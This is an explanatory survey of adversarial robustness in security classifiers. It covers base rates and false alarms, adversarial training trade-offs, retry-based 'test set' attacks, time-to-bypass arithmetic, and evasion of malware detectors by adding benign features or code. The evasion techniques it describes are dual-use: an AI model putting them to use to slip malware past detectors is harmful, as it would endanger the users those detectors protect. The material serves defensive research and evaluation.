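# When robustness to adversarial examples makes a system less secure: evidence from security-sensitive classifiers

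## What adversarial robustness measures and what a defender needs

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning classifier's ability to stay accurate when someone alters its inputs to make it err. In computer security, the classifier is usually a detector, which labels files, emails, images, network traffic or chatbot prompts as malicious or harmless. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first demonstrations of such attacks to 2004 for spam filters and 2013 for deep neural networks. The best-known defence, adversarial training, trains the classifier on altered inputs. This also changes how it classifies unaltered inputs, so a detector can become harder to fool but worse at catching ordinary malware.

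### Scores, thresholds and rare attacks

A detector gives each input a score, which is higher the more malicious the input looks, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold the defender chooses. The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The possible pairs of rates form the detector's ROC curve, and the defender picks one point on it by setting the threshold.

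Which point is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. That makes 20 intrusive records in a million. Suppose a detector flags all 20 and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. It produces 20 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds of them to be real, the false alarm rate must fall to about 1 in 100,000. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

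$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are malicious, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate. When $\pi$ is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on $F$. If the detector in the example catches only 70% of intrusive records at the same false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 58% of its alarms are still real.

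Axelsson assumed that an operator could tolerate at most one false alarm for every true alarm, and thought even this limit generous. He relied on evidence from settings such as power stations and paper mills because nobody had run the experiment on security staff. The problem also arises when attacks are less rare. In an example from *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), about one input in a hundred is malicious, and a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate still raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it detects.

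### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a classifier err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer this broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because it emphasizes who supplied the input rather than what the input looks like. For a detector, the most important case is evasion, in which the attacker gets a malicious input classified as harmless.

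Most of the research literature works with something narrower. It starts from an input $x$ that the classifier handles correctly, usually a photograph written as a list of numbers, and lets the attacker add a small change $\delta$. The attacker may choose any $\delta$ from a set

$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

where $\|\delta\|_p$ is a norm, a measure of the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the change as a whole. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, set the budget at 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each colour value in a picture has 256 possible levels, and the attacker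 may move it by at most eight.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every change in $\Delta$. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of useful size, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. Croce and colleagues measured 18.5% robust accuracy for one model under a standard set of attacks, but only 7.4% when they restarted one of those attacks 30 times instead of once.

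Robust accuracy is therefore always measured for a particular $\Delta$, but an attacker on a real system can go outside it. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally and crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past the copyright detector. The changes are obvious, but the viewers don't mind. Malware writers have even more freedom, since the file only has to keep working and they can choose which file to start from. NIST reports that researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

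Small numerical changes can also include some that no attacker could make. If a detector represents a program as a list of measurements, some altered lists correspond to no program that could run. A realizable attack is a change that produces a working file, message or traffic flow. Robustness to unrealizable changes does not improve security, and it may still reduce accuracy.

### Adversarial training

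Ordinary training picks the classifier's internal parameters so as to make its average error on the training data small. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that calculation. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $\hat{D}$ for the training data, over which $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier's answer departs from the correct label. The inner maximum represents the attacker choosing the permitted change to the input that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum represents the defender adjusting the parameters to keep that worst-case loss low, on average. In practice, training alternates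 between searching for damaging changes to a batch of inputs and updating $\theta$ on the altered batch with its correct labels.

A hardened detector is one that has been changed in this way, or by some other defence, to make it more robust. The formula has no term for the false alarm rate or for unmodified inputs, which are inputs that nobody has altered to fool the classifier, though they may still be malicious. The training protects only against the perturbations in $\Delta$.

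### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues built a toy model in which the conflict is provable. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for malicious and $-1$ for harmless, with equal probability (the security reading is an addition; the model itself is abstract). The classifier sees one reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

- The reliable feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise.
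- Each weak feature is a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and centre $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small.

When $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.04$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51.6% of the time. The average of all 10,000 features has the same mean as each feature, $0.04y$, but a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.01$. Its sign is therefore wrong only when noise moves it more than four standard deviations toward the wrong sign, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right more than 99.99% of the time. Ordinary training finds this solution because it favours any feature that improves accuracy.

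An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.08$ per feature can move the centre of every weak feature from $0.04y$ to $-0.04y$, and their average then points to the wrong label almost every time. The reliable feature is $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.08 cannot change its sign. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier leads to a model that is right 95% of the time with or without the attacker. This model is much more accurate under attack, but without an attack it flags 5% of harmless inputs. On a million log records, that would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day, compared with about 30 for the classifier that uses the weak features.

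A more sophisticated classifier faces the same limit. After the attack, a malicious input whose reliable feature is correct has $x_1 = +1$ and weak features that look harmless. An unmodified harmless input looks the same in the 5% of cases where its reliable feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both inputs the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Suppose it is 99% accurate on unmodified inputs. Even if all its errors fall among the 5% with a misleading reliable feature, it gets only a fifth of that group wrong, so it can correctly classify at most a fifth of the attacked inputs whose reliable feature is correct. Those inputs make up 95% of the total, so a fifth of them is 19% of all attacked inputs. In general, the theorem shows that a classifier with error rate $e$ on unmodified inputs has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$. This limit is 76% when ordinary accuracy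 is 96%, and 95% when ordinary accuracy is 95%.

Real data need not resemble this model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the same structure in photographs. They call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, meaning the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when the attacker picks the worst $\delta$ in $\Delta$ for each input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, like the weak features in the toy model.

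In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took training pictures from CIFAR-10, chose a random target class for each, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the picture to that class. They then relabelled the picture with the target class. To a person, the new pictures look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these pictures still scored 63.3% on the original, correctly labelled test set, compared with about 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. In the opposite experiment, they rebuilt the pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained model used, and ordinary training on these produced a fairly robust network. On this account, adversarial training reduces accuracy because it stops the model from using features that help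 predict the class but are easy for an attacker to manipulate.

Ilyas and colleagues note that their account doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of trained weights rather than any feature of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features deserve the name, arguing that a model should also be able to learn good representations from truly useful features alone. The difference between bugs and forgeable clues matters to a defender because removing a clue loses whatever accuracy it provided, while removing a bug should lose none. Detectors do learn forgeable clues. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, Hoffman (2021) describes researchers who found that a commercial antivirus engine strongly associated certain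 character sequences with benign files, and who got malware past it by appending them.

### How general the conflict is

The toy model depends on its two classes overlapping. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found no such overlap in real images, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of test and training pictures from different classes lies 0.220 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, about seven times the largest change usually allowed, 0.031. When every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and stays so under any change smaller than $r$. So a robust and accurate classifier exists in principle, and Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for not finding it. The robust models they tested did far better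 on training data than on new data, and dropout, a standard remedy, narrowed the gap in some cases.

NIST nevertheless calls the trade-off "inherent", which is more than these results support. But the results offer only limited reassurance. The existence proof doesn't provide a way to train the classifier, and the measurements cover only four image datasets, in which nothing was disguised to look like something else. Malware authors have a strong incentive to close the gap between their files and harmless ones.

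In practice, robust models have continued to lose accuracy on unmodified pictures, by widely varying amounts. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust image models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models. The table gives the average change in accuracy on unmodified pictures relative to an ordinary model of the same or a closely related architecture, and then the average for exact matches only.

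| Data and budget | Robust models | Change, all matches (points) | Change, exact matches (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 |

CIFAR-100 has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but a hundred classes instead of ten, and robust models lose roughly twice as much accuracy on it. In two cases a robust model was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.4 points each time.

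The effect on ordinary accuracy also depends on the training method. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), training against a stronger attacker cut accuracy on unmodified pictures from about 82% to 78%, while robust accuracy rose by less than half a point. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists gentler approaches: training objectives that explicitly balance the two kinds of accuracy, and the use of additional unlabelled data. When training data are scarce, adversarial training can even improve accuracy on unmodified inputs. Tsipras and colleagues found this with a small sample of handwritten digits, because the altered copies acted as extra data. As the sample grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy.

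### Three ways to become less secure

An image benchmark counts all mistakes equally. For a detector, missed attacks and false alarms harm different people, and a drop in accuracy can mean more of either.

A hardened detector may miss more unmodified attacks. Hoffman points out that in most uses of machine learning, a developer trades performance in normal conditions against safety from attackers. In security, the model is meant to predict attackers, so the trade is between one kind of threat and another. His example is a detector of traffic between malware and its control servers, which may become worse at spotting undisguised traffic when it is trained on disguised traffic. The hardened detector is the better choice only when the proportion of adversarial inputs is above a threshold called the break-even attack share.

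The detector may also raise more false alarms. People who review its alarms then miss real attacks among the false ones, and if it blocks automatically, it also blocks more legitimate mail and software.

Attackers may also get past a detector with higher robust accuracy sooner than one with lower robust accuracy. Time to bypass is the number of attempts, queries or hours an attacker needs to get one malicious input through. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one error, and a mistake on an unmodified input works as well as a mistake on a crafted one.

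Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, so neither error rate is informative without the other. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unmodified malware at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and after hardening it still catches 95%, but at a false alarm rate of 0.9%. A defender with only enough staff for the original number of alarms can't handle nine times as many, and will raise the threshold until the rate is back at 0.1%. If the scores of malicious and harmless files follow bell curves of equal width, the hardened detector then catches about 82% of the malware, 13 points less than before hardening.

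The same confusion can make a defence look better than it is. Lowering the threshold makes a detector flag more inputs of every kind, including adversarial examples, and a detector that flags every input cannot be evaded. A fair comparison therefore sets the original and the hardened detector to the same false alarm rate, one the defender could tolerate, and then measures how many unmodified attacks and how many adversarial ones each catches. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* similarly recommends comparing ROC curves only up to tractable false alarm rates. It also warns against choosing the threshold on the test data, because real traffic is more varied and the same threshold may then give a quite different rate. Even if the threshold is chosen on separate data, its false alarm rate will eventually change because both malicious and harmless inputs change over time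 (drift).

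## Image classifiers and the attacker who simply tries again

Most research on adversarial robustness has used image classifiers. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton reviewed the defences that other researchers had proposed. They considered what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong.

Every defence in their survey was open to this attack, because every defended model still misclassified some unmodified test images. They list eleven papers whose defences had raised the error rate on such images, which made those models more exposed to the test set attack than the undefended models they replaced. The evidence was in the papers' own results, which reported lower accuracy on unmodified images alongside higher robustness.

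The share of unmodified malicious inputs that a detector misses is the only part of its ordinary error that directly helps an attacker who retries. Extra false alarms help this attacker only if the defender raises the threshold to reduce them.

### What the attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues had a broader complaint, which was that researchers were studying a game few real attackers play. In well over fifty papers, the attacker gets a random input and must stay within a perturbation budget. They proposed sorting attackers by what they are free to submit:

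| Type of input | Who picks the starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: nobody could notice the change | Not the attacker | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation: any change that keeps the content | Not the attacker | Posting a compromising picture of a particular person |
| Non-suspicious input: anything that looks genuine to a human | The attacker | A disguise that gets a banned person past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
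| Content-constrained input: anything that carries the required content | The attacker | Spam, malware, or any objectionable image |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research", Gilmer et al. (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found none. Subtlety may delay discovery, but an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can usually make a larger one or start from a different input. Papers often used the example of a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over is easier and works every time.

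The starting point also determines whether an attacker can retry with a different input. Someone who wants to get any objectionable image onto a social network can keep submitting new ones until the filter misses one, but this doesn't help someone who wants to post one particular photograph. Similarly, some spammers need to deliver a certain message, while others will settle for any.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained classifier by Aleksander Madry and colleagues against attacks outside the limits it was trained for. The classifier was trained on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the new test, the digits stood in for forbidden pictures, so the attacker could make any change that left the digit recognisable.

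The first attack changed only background pixels, at least a short distance from the pen strokes, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. The second drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It needed no knowledge of the model or its training data, and took a median of 6 queries to cause an error. These results show that resistance to small changes gave almost no protection against large, crude ones. Without an undefended model for comparison, we can't tell whether hardening made the classifier worse.

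They concluded that "degrading test error should be assumed to make a system less secure", though a defender can rebut this presumption. If a defence makes ordinary errors more common, they ask its designers to explain why the intended application can tolerate those errors.

### Time to bypass

How much the extra errors help an attacker follows from a short calculation. Suppose a detector flags each unmodified malicious input with probability $d$, independently of the others. The attacker first succeeds on attempt $k$ if the detector catches $k-1$ inputs and then misses one, which has probability $d^{k-1}(1-d)$. The mean number of attempts is therefore

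$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,d^{\,k-1}(1-d) = \frac{1}{1-d}$$

An attacker needs an average of 100 attempts to get through when the detection rate is 99%, and 20 when it is 95%. Losing those four percentage points multiplies the misses by five. Many attackers will need fewer attempts than the average, because a few unlucky ones raise it. Half get through within 69 attempts at the higher detection rate and within 14 at the lower one.

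The attacker can also pick one malicious input and search for a perturbation that gets it through. If the search takes $Q$ queries, and a query costs as much as an attempt, a sensible attacker takes the cheaper route:

$$T = \min\left(\frac{1}{1-d},\; Q\right)$$

In two invented examples, hardening lowers the detection rate from 99% to 95% and raises the number of queries a search takes to 5,000. The examples differ only in how many queries a search takes before hardening, which is 500 in the first and 10 in the second.

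| Invented example | Retrying (mean attempts) | Searching (queries) | Time to bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before hardening | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| First, after hardening | 20 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Second, before hardening | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Second, after hardening | 20 | 5,000 | 20 |

In the first example, hardening makes the system less secure because the attacker was already better off retrying, and retrying has become five times easier. In the second, hardening removes a search that took very little effort, so the attacker falls back on retrying and needs twice as long as before.

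The 5,000 queries don't affect either result. Once a detector misses one malicious input in 20, extra robustness can't raise the time to bypass above 20 queries. With these detection rates, hardening helps only if an attacker could find an adversarial example for the original detector in fewer than 20 queries.

In practice, an attempt may take more effort than a query, because each retry needs a fresh malicious input, while each query in a search may be a slight variation on the last. Suppose that in the first example a fresh input takes 50 times as much effort as a query. The easiest way past the original detector is then to search, which takes 500 queries. The easiest way past the hardened one is to retry, which takes effort equivalent to 1,000 queries. Hardening now doubles the attacker's effort instead of reducing it.

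Limits on the number of attempts favour the detector that catches more unmodified attacks. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social network might ban a user the first time they upload a forbidden image. An attacker allowed $n$ attempts has a probability of $1-d^n$ of succeeding by retrying. If $n$ is 3, hardening raises this from about 3% to 14%. The limits favour the same detector even in the second example, provided the search needs all ten of its queries and the attacker has to run them against the live system. An attacker with a private copy of the detector can search for as long as they like without risking a ban.

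### When attempts are correlated

The formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. But a detector that catches one file from a malware family will probably catch related files, and may miss the whole family if it misses the first.

In the extreme case, each attacker has a stock of inputs that the detector either always catches or always misses. With a detection rate of 95%, 5% of attackers get in on their first attempt. The other 95% never get in by retrying alone, which makes the mean number of attempts infinite, so they have to search for an input that works. This reverses the result of the first example, because hardening now raises the average number of queries. Before hardening, 1% of attackers need one query and 99% need 500, for an average of about 495. After hardening, the average is about 4,750. But hardening also raises the share of attackers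 who get in immediately from 1% to 5%, which may matter more to a defender who can't tolerate a single breach.

Most attackers fall somewhere between these extremes. When some attackers have better chances than others, the true mean number of attempts is higher than $1/(1-d)$, so the formula gives a lower bound. It should be most accurate for attackers with many varied images, such as someone who will post any objectionable image. It fails for someone with a single photograph, because most classifiers give the same file the same score every time.

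### Goodfellow's dissent

Ian Goodfellow, one of the 2018 paper's five authors, disagreed with part of its argument and explained why in a separate subsection. The others had reasoned that a classifier which makes mistakes on a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow thought that volume was usually irrelevant to security, and that what mattered was how easy the errors are to find and how reliably an attacker can repeat them. It also matters whether different models make the same errors, because if they do, an attacker can find errors on one model and use them against another.

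His example was the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that calculates one altered version of each input. The images it can produce occupy zero volume in the space of all possible images, but most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability. An attacker can easily exploit these errors because they know exactly which images to try.

An earlier result that Gilmer and colleagues cite also supports him. On one synthetic dataset, an attacker searching efficiently could reliably find a model's errors even when its ordinary error rate was below one in 100 million. Trying ordinary inputs until one was misclassified would have taken more than 100 million attempts on average.

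The majority's presumption gives the right answer in the first invented example and the wrong one in the second, where the original detector's errors were rare but took only ten queries to find. Goodfellow's test gives the right answer in both, as long as "easy to find" includes finding errors by retrying. Someone who measured only the number of queries a search takes would see it rise from 500 to 5,000 in the first example and conclude that the system had become more secure.

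Repeatability can change the first example too. Suppose the attacker wants to get $N$ different malicious inputs through, and that a perturbation, once found, works on every later input at a cost of one attempt each. The total cost is then:

- before hardening, the smaller of $100N$ and $500+N$;
- after hardening, the smaller of $20N$ and $5{,}000+N$.

Hardening reduces the effort of an attack if the number of inputs, $N$, is 26 or less, and increases it if $N$ is 27 or more. For 1,000 inputs, the effort rises from 1,500 to 6,000. So hardening would help an intruder who needs to get one file past a company's filter, but hinder a spammer with thousands of different messages.

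Goodfellow seems to be right about what a defender should want to know, but it is hard to measure because it depends on which attacks people will think of and what resources those attacks will require. Anyone with a test set can measure ordinary error, so the majority's presumption is a reasonable default when little is known about the attackers. Goodfellow would instead choose a model by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison in the paper, a hardened image model becomes worthwhile once attackers are present 7.1% of the time.

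### Edits that change what a picture shows

Hardening can also create errors that ordinary test images don't reveal. The usual adversarial example changes the classifier's answer without changing what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small edits that changed what the image showed but not the classifier's answer. In one case, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and models that were too insensitive to such edits still labelled it 3.

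If $f(x)$ is the classifier's label for an input and $O(x)$ is the label a person would give, they look for an edited input $x^*$ such that

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \neq O(x), \qquad \|x^*-x\| \le \varepsilon$$

The person must still recognise $x^*$ as belonging to some class. Without the limit on the size of the edit, the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could use any ordinary 5 that the model mistakes for a 3, as in the test set attack.

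The problem arises because norms are a poor measure of meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which they replaced the bird with a pineapple, and another to which they added almost invisible noise. Both changes have the same $\ell_2$ size. A model that gives the same label after any change of that size will still label the pineapple a goldfinch, but making it sensitive to all such changes would also make it react to the noise. They prove that finding a measure of distance without this conflict is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because with such a measure one could classify any input correctly by comparing it with a single example of each class.

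For their main experiment, they wrote a program that took an MNIST digit, found a similar-looking training image of a different digit, and changed the first to look more like the second, with a limit on how much each pixel could change. They also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, 37% of the automated edits and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

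The table shows how often each of three models gave the new label when people labeled a modified digit differently from the original. One is undefended, one is adversarially trained with a budget of 0.3, and the third, Binary-ABS, is a robust model of a different design. The first row is for unmodified digits.

| Edit | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 99% |
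| A few pixels, by any amount | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| All pixels, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| All pixels, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The models do better with a budget of 0.4 than with 0.3 because a larger edit is more likely to change the model's answer as well. The 0.3 row comes from a small sample, since only 21 of the 100 automated edits at that size changed what people saw. But the undefended model did best against all three kinds of edit, a difference the first row does not show.

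The adversarially trained model is Madry's, which Gilmer and colleagues had defeated with random lines. It classifies 99% of ordinary digits correctly, so an attacker using unmodified digits would typically need about 69 attempts to cause an error, compared with six using the lines.

A mathematical guarantee did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model whose designers had proved that, for at least 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could change the model's output from the correct label. On the 100 automated edits, the model kept the original label 96 times, consistent with the guarantee. But many of the edited images no longer showed the original digit, and the model matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade edits it matched them 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it assumed that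 changes of that size never alter the right answer.

The harm also extended further beyond the training budget than the benefit did. A model trained with a budget of 0.3 was 92% accurate against ordinary adversarial examples of that size, but only 7% accurate at 0.4. Yet a model trained with a budget of 0.2 was worse than the undefended one against meaning-changing edits of 0.3 or more.

Tramèr and colleagues explain why ordinary accuracy can stay high despite this. MNIST images are centred and cleaned up, which creates clues that would be unreliable elsewhere. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, and a change of 0.4 per pixel doesn't destroy it. A model can use this clue to become very robust, even though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Such clues are the opposite of the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' toy model,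 which were useful but too easy to change. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the models less dependent on these clues, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

For a detector, the equivalent attack would start with something harmless and make the smallest edit that makes it malicious. A hardened detector might still classify it as harmless. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this on a detector. They chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes, and they expected the same problem to appear in other tasks once models became robust enough.

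### Accuracy and robustness since 2018

The best hardened image models now lose much less ordinary accuracy than those Gilmer and colleagues reviewed. The table gives CIFAR-10 figures from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026, with the usual budget of 8/255. The last column applies the formula for retrying and counts any mislabelled image as a success for the attacker.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean attempts by retrying |
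|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 19 |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 8 |
| Highest robust accuracy, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 16 |
| Highest ordinary accuracy among robust models, 2024 | 95.23% | 68.06% | 21 |

In 2018, hardening a model more than halved the number of attempts an attacker needed. With the most robust current model, that number falls by about a sixth. The model in the last row combines a standard network with a robust one and makes slightly fewer ordinary errors than the undefended reference model.

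This comparison favors the newer models because the one with the highest robust accuracy is a much larger network than the reference model, and its designers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. An ordinary model of the same size, trained with the same extra data, would probably also be more accurate than the reference model. Bunzel's comparison of matched architectures is better evidence of how much robustness reduces accuracy.

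Robustness is also far from complete. An attacker who knows everything about the leading CIFAR-10 model can make it fail on more than a quarter of pictures within the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-100, the top model on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

Robust training can improve security in another way, by making adversarial inputs easier to recognise. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, published in October, add a component that refuses suspicious inputs before the classifier's answer takes effect. It uses the margin $q$, the gap between the classifier's score for its chosen class and its score for the runner-up. If a change $\delta$ turns an input $x$ into $\hat{x}$ and alters the classifier's answer, then

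$$q(\hat{x}) \le cL\|\delta\| - q(x)$$

where $L$ limits how fast the classifier's scores can change as the input changes, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the norm. A small change can push an input only a short way into the wrong class, so a successful adversarial example must have a small margin. The added component estimates $L$ near each input and refuses those whose margins are too small for the chosen budget.

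Many unmodified pictures also have small margins. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, one version of the component rejected every adversarial example in the test, but also 93.6% of unmodified pictures. When Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier adversarially, the component rejected 32.2% of unmodified pictures and still caught at least 99% of adversarial examples. They attribute the improvement to larger margins on unmodified pictures, which make those pictures easier to distinguish from adversarial examples.

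This is a large gain, but few services could refuse a third of their ordinary inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a content moderation system could send refused images to human reviewers. A site with a million uploads a day would then need about 322,000 reviews a day. Their detection rate also covers only adversarial examples within the budget. If the classifier confidently mistakes an unmodified forbidden image for a permitted one, the component lets it through, and the error counts neither as a missed attack nor as a false alarm. An attacker who simply tries again needs this kind of error, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether adversarial training made it more or less common.

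## Malware detectors trained on adversarial samples

An attack on a malware detector is realizable only if the altered malware still runs, so adversarial training for malware needs different alterations from those used on images. Several studies count missed malware and false alarms separately, which makes the results easier to interpret.

### Altering a program that must still run

Many detectors inspect a program without running it. They look for thousands of features, such as the permissions an app requests or the system functions it calls, and record each as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, used 22,761 Windows system functions as features. An attacker can usually add a call to a function without affecting what the malware does, but removing one may break it. They therefore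 let the attacker turn any 0 into a 1, but never the reverse. For a program with feature list $x$ of length $m$, the permitted versions are

$$S(x)=\{\bar{x}\in\{0,1\}^m : \bar{x}_j \ge x_j \text{ for every } j\}$$

A program with the features (1, 0, 0) has four permitted versions: itself, (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Each absent feature doubles the number of versions, so nobody could list them all for a real program. Instead, the training algorithm estimates which additions would raise the detector's loss most and makes those.

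Al-Dujaili and colleagues altered only the malware, since authors of harmless software have no reason to make it look malicious. In a batch of $s$ files, of which the first $r$ are malicious, they minimised

$$\frac{1}{s}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{r}\max_{\bar{x}_i\in S(x_i)} L(\bar{x}_i, 1;\theta)+\sum_{i=r+1}^{s}L(x_i, 0;\theta)\right]$$

where 1 is the label for malicious and 0 the label for harmless. The altered malware has features typical of harmless software, and the detector learns to flag it anyway. Harmless programs with a similar mix of features then become more likely to set off an alarm. On this reasoning, we should expect the training to produce more detections and more false alarms.

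Even permitted feature changes may be impossible to make in a real program, because some features depend on others. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by modifying the program itself. Their attack copies self-contained pieces of code from harmless apps into malware, and each piece adds a known set of features. They consider an attack fully realistic only if an attacker could make the change in practice, the malware still works as before, it looks plausible to someone inspecting it, and the change survives any clean-up the defender does before classification.

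Realistic adversarial examples are slow to generate. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack that changes only the feature list takes less than a tenth of a second per example, while one that rebuilds the app takes more than 200 seconds. Working out in advance how each code change affects the features reduces this time to about one second. Even then, training a neural network can take about 15 hours for each pass through the data.

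### Early studies and their thresholds

In *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection* (2017), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues were among the first to try adversarial training on Android malware. They found that the number of adversarial examples used in training needed careful control. According to Podschwadt and Takabi's *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019), adding more than 100 made the neural network more vulnerable. Bostani and colleagues have since questioned how realistic the attack was. The attack added entries to the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions, and a defender could remove these entries before classification.

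Al-Dujaili and colleagues later measured the effect on ordinary files as well as crafted malware. They applied Grosse's method and four of their own to Windows programs, using 19,000 malicious files, 19,000 harmless ones and a network with three hidden layers of 300 units. Without hardening, the network caught 91.9% of unmodified malware and flagged 8.2% of harmless files, but four of the five attacks got 99.7% of crafted malware past it.

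Grosse's method cut the false alarm rate to 4.3%, but detection of unmodified malware fell to 86.0%. An attacker who kept submitting new malware would have needed about 7 attempts on average to evade detection, instead of 12. The most robust network, trained with a method that adds features partly at random, caught 94.3% of unmodified malware but flagged 11.8% of harmless files. Grosse's attack still got 35.0% of malware past this network, while none of the other four attacks got more than 7.0% past it.

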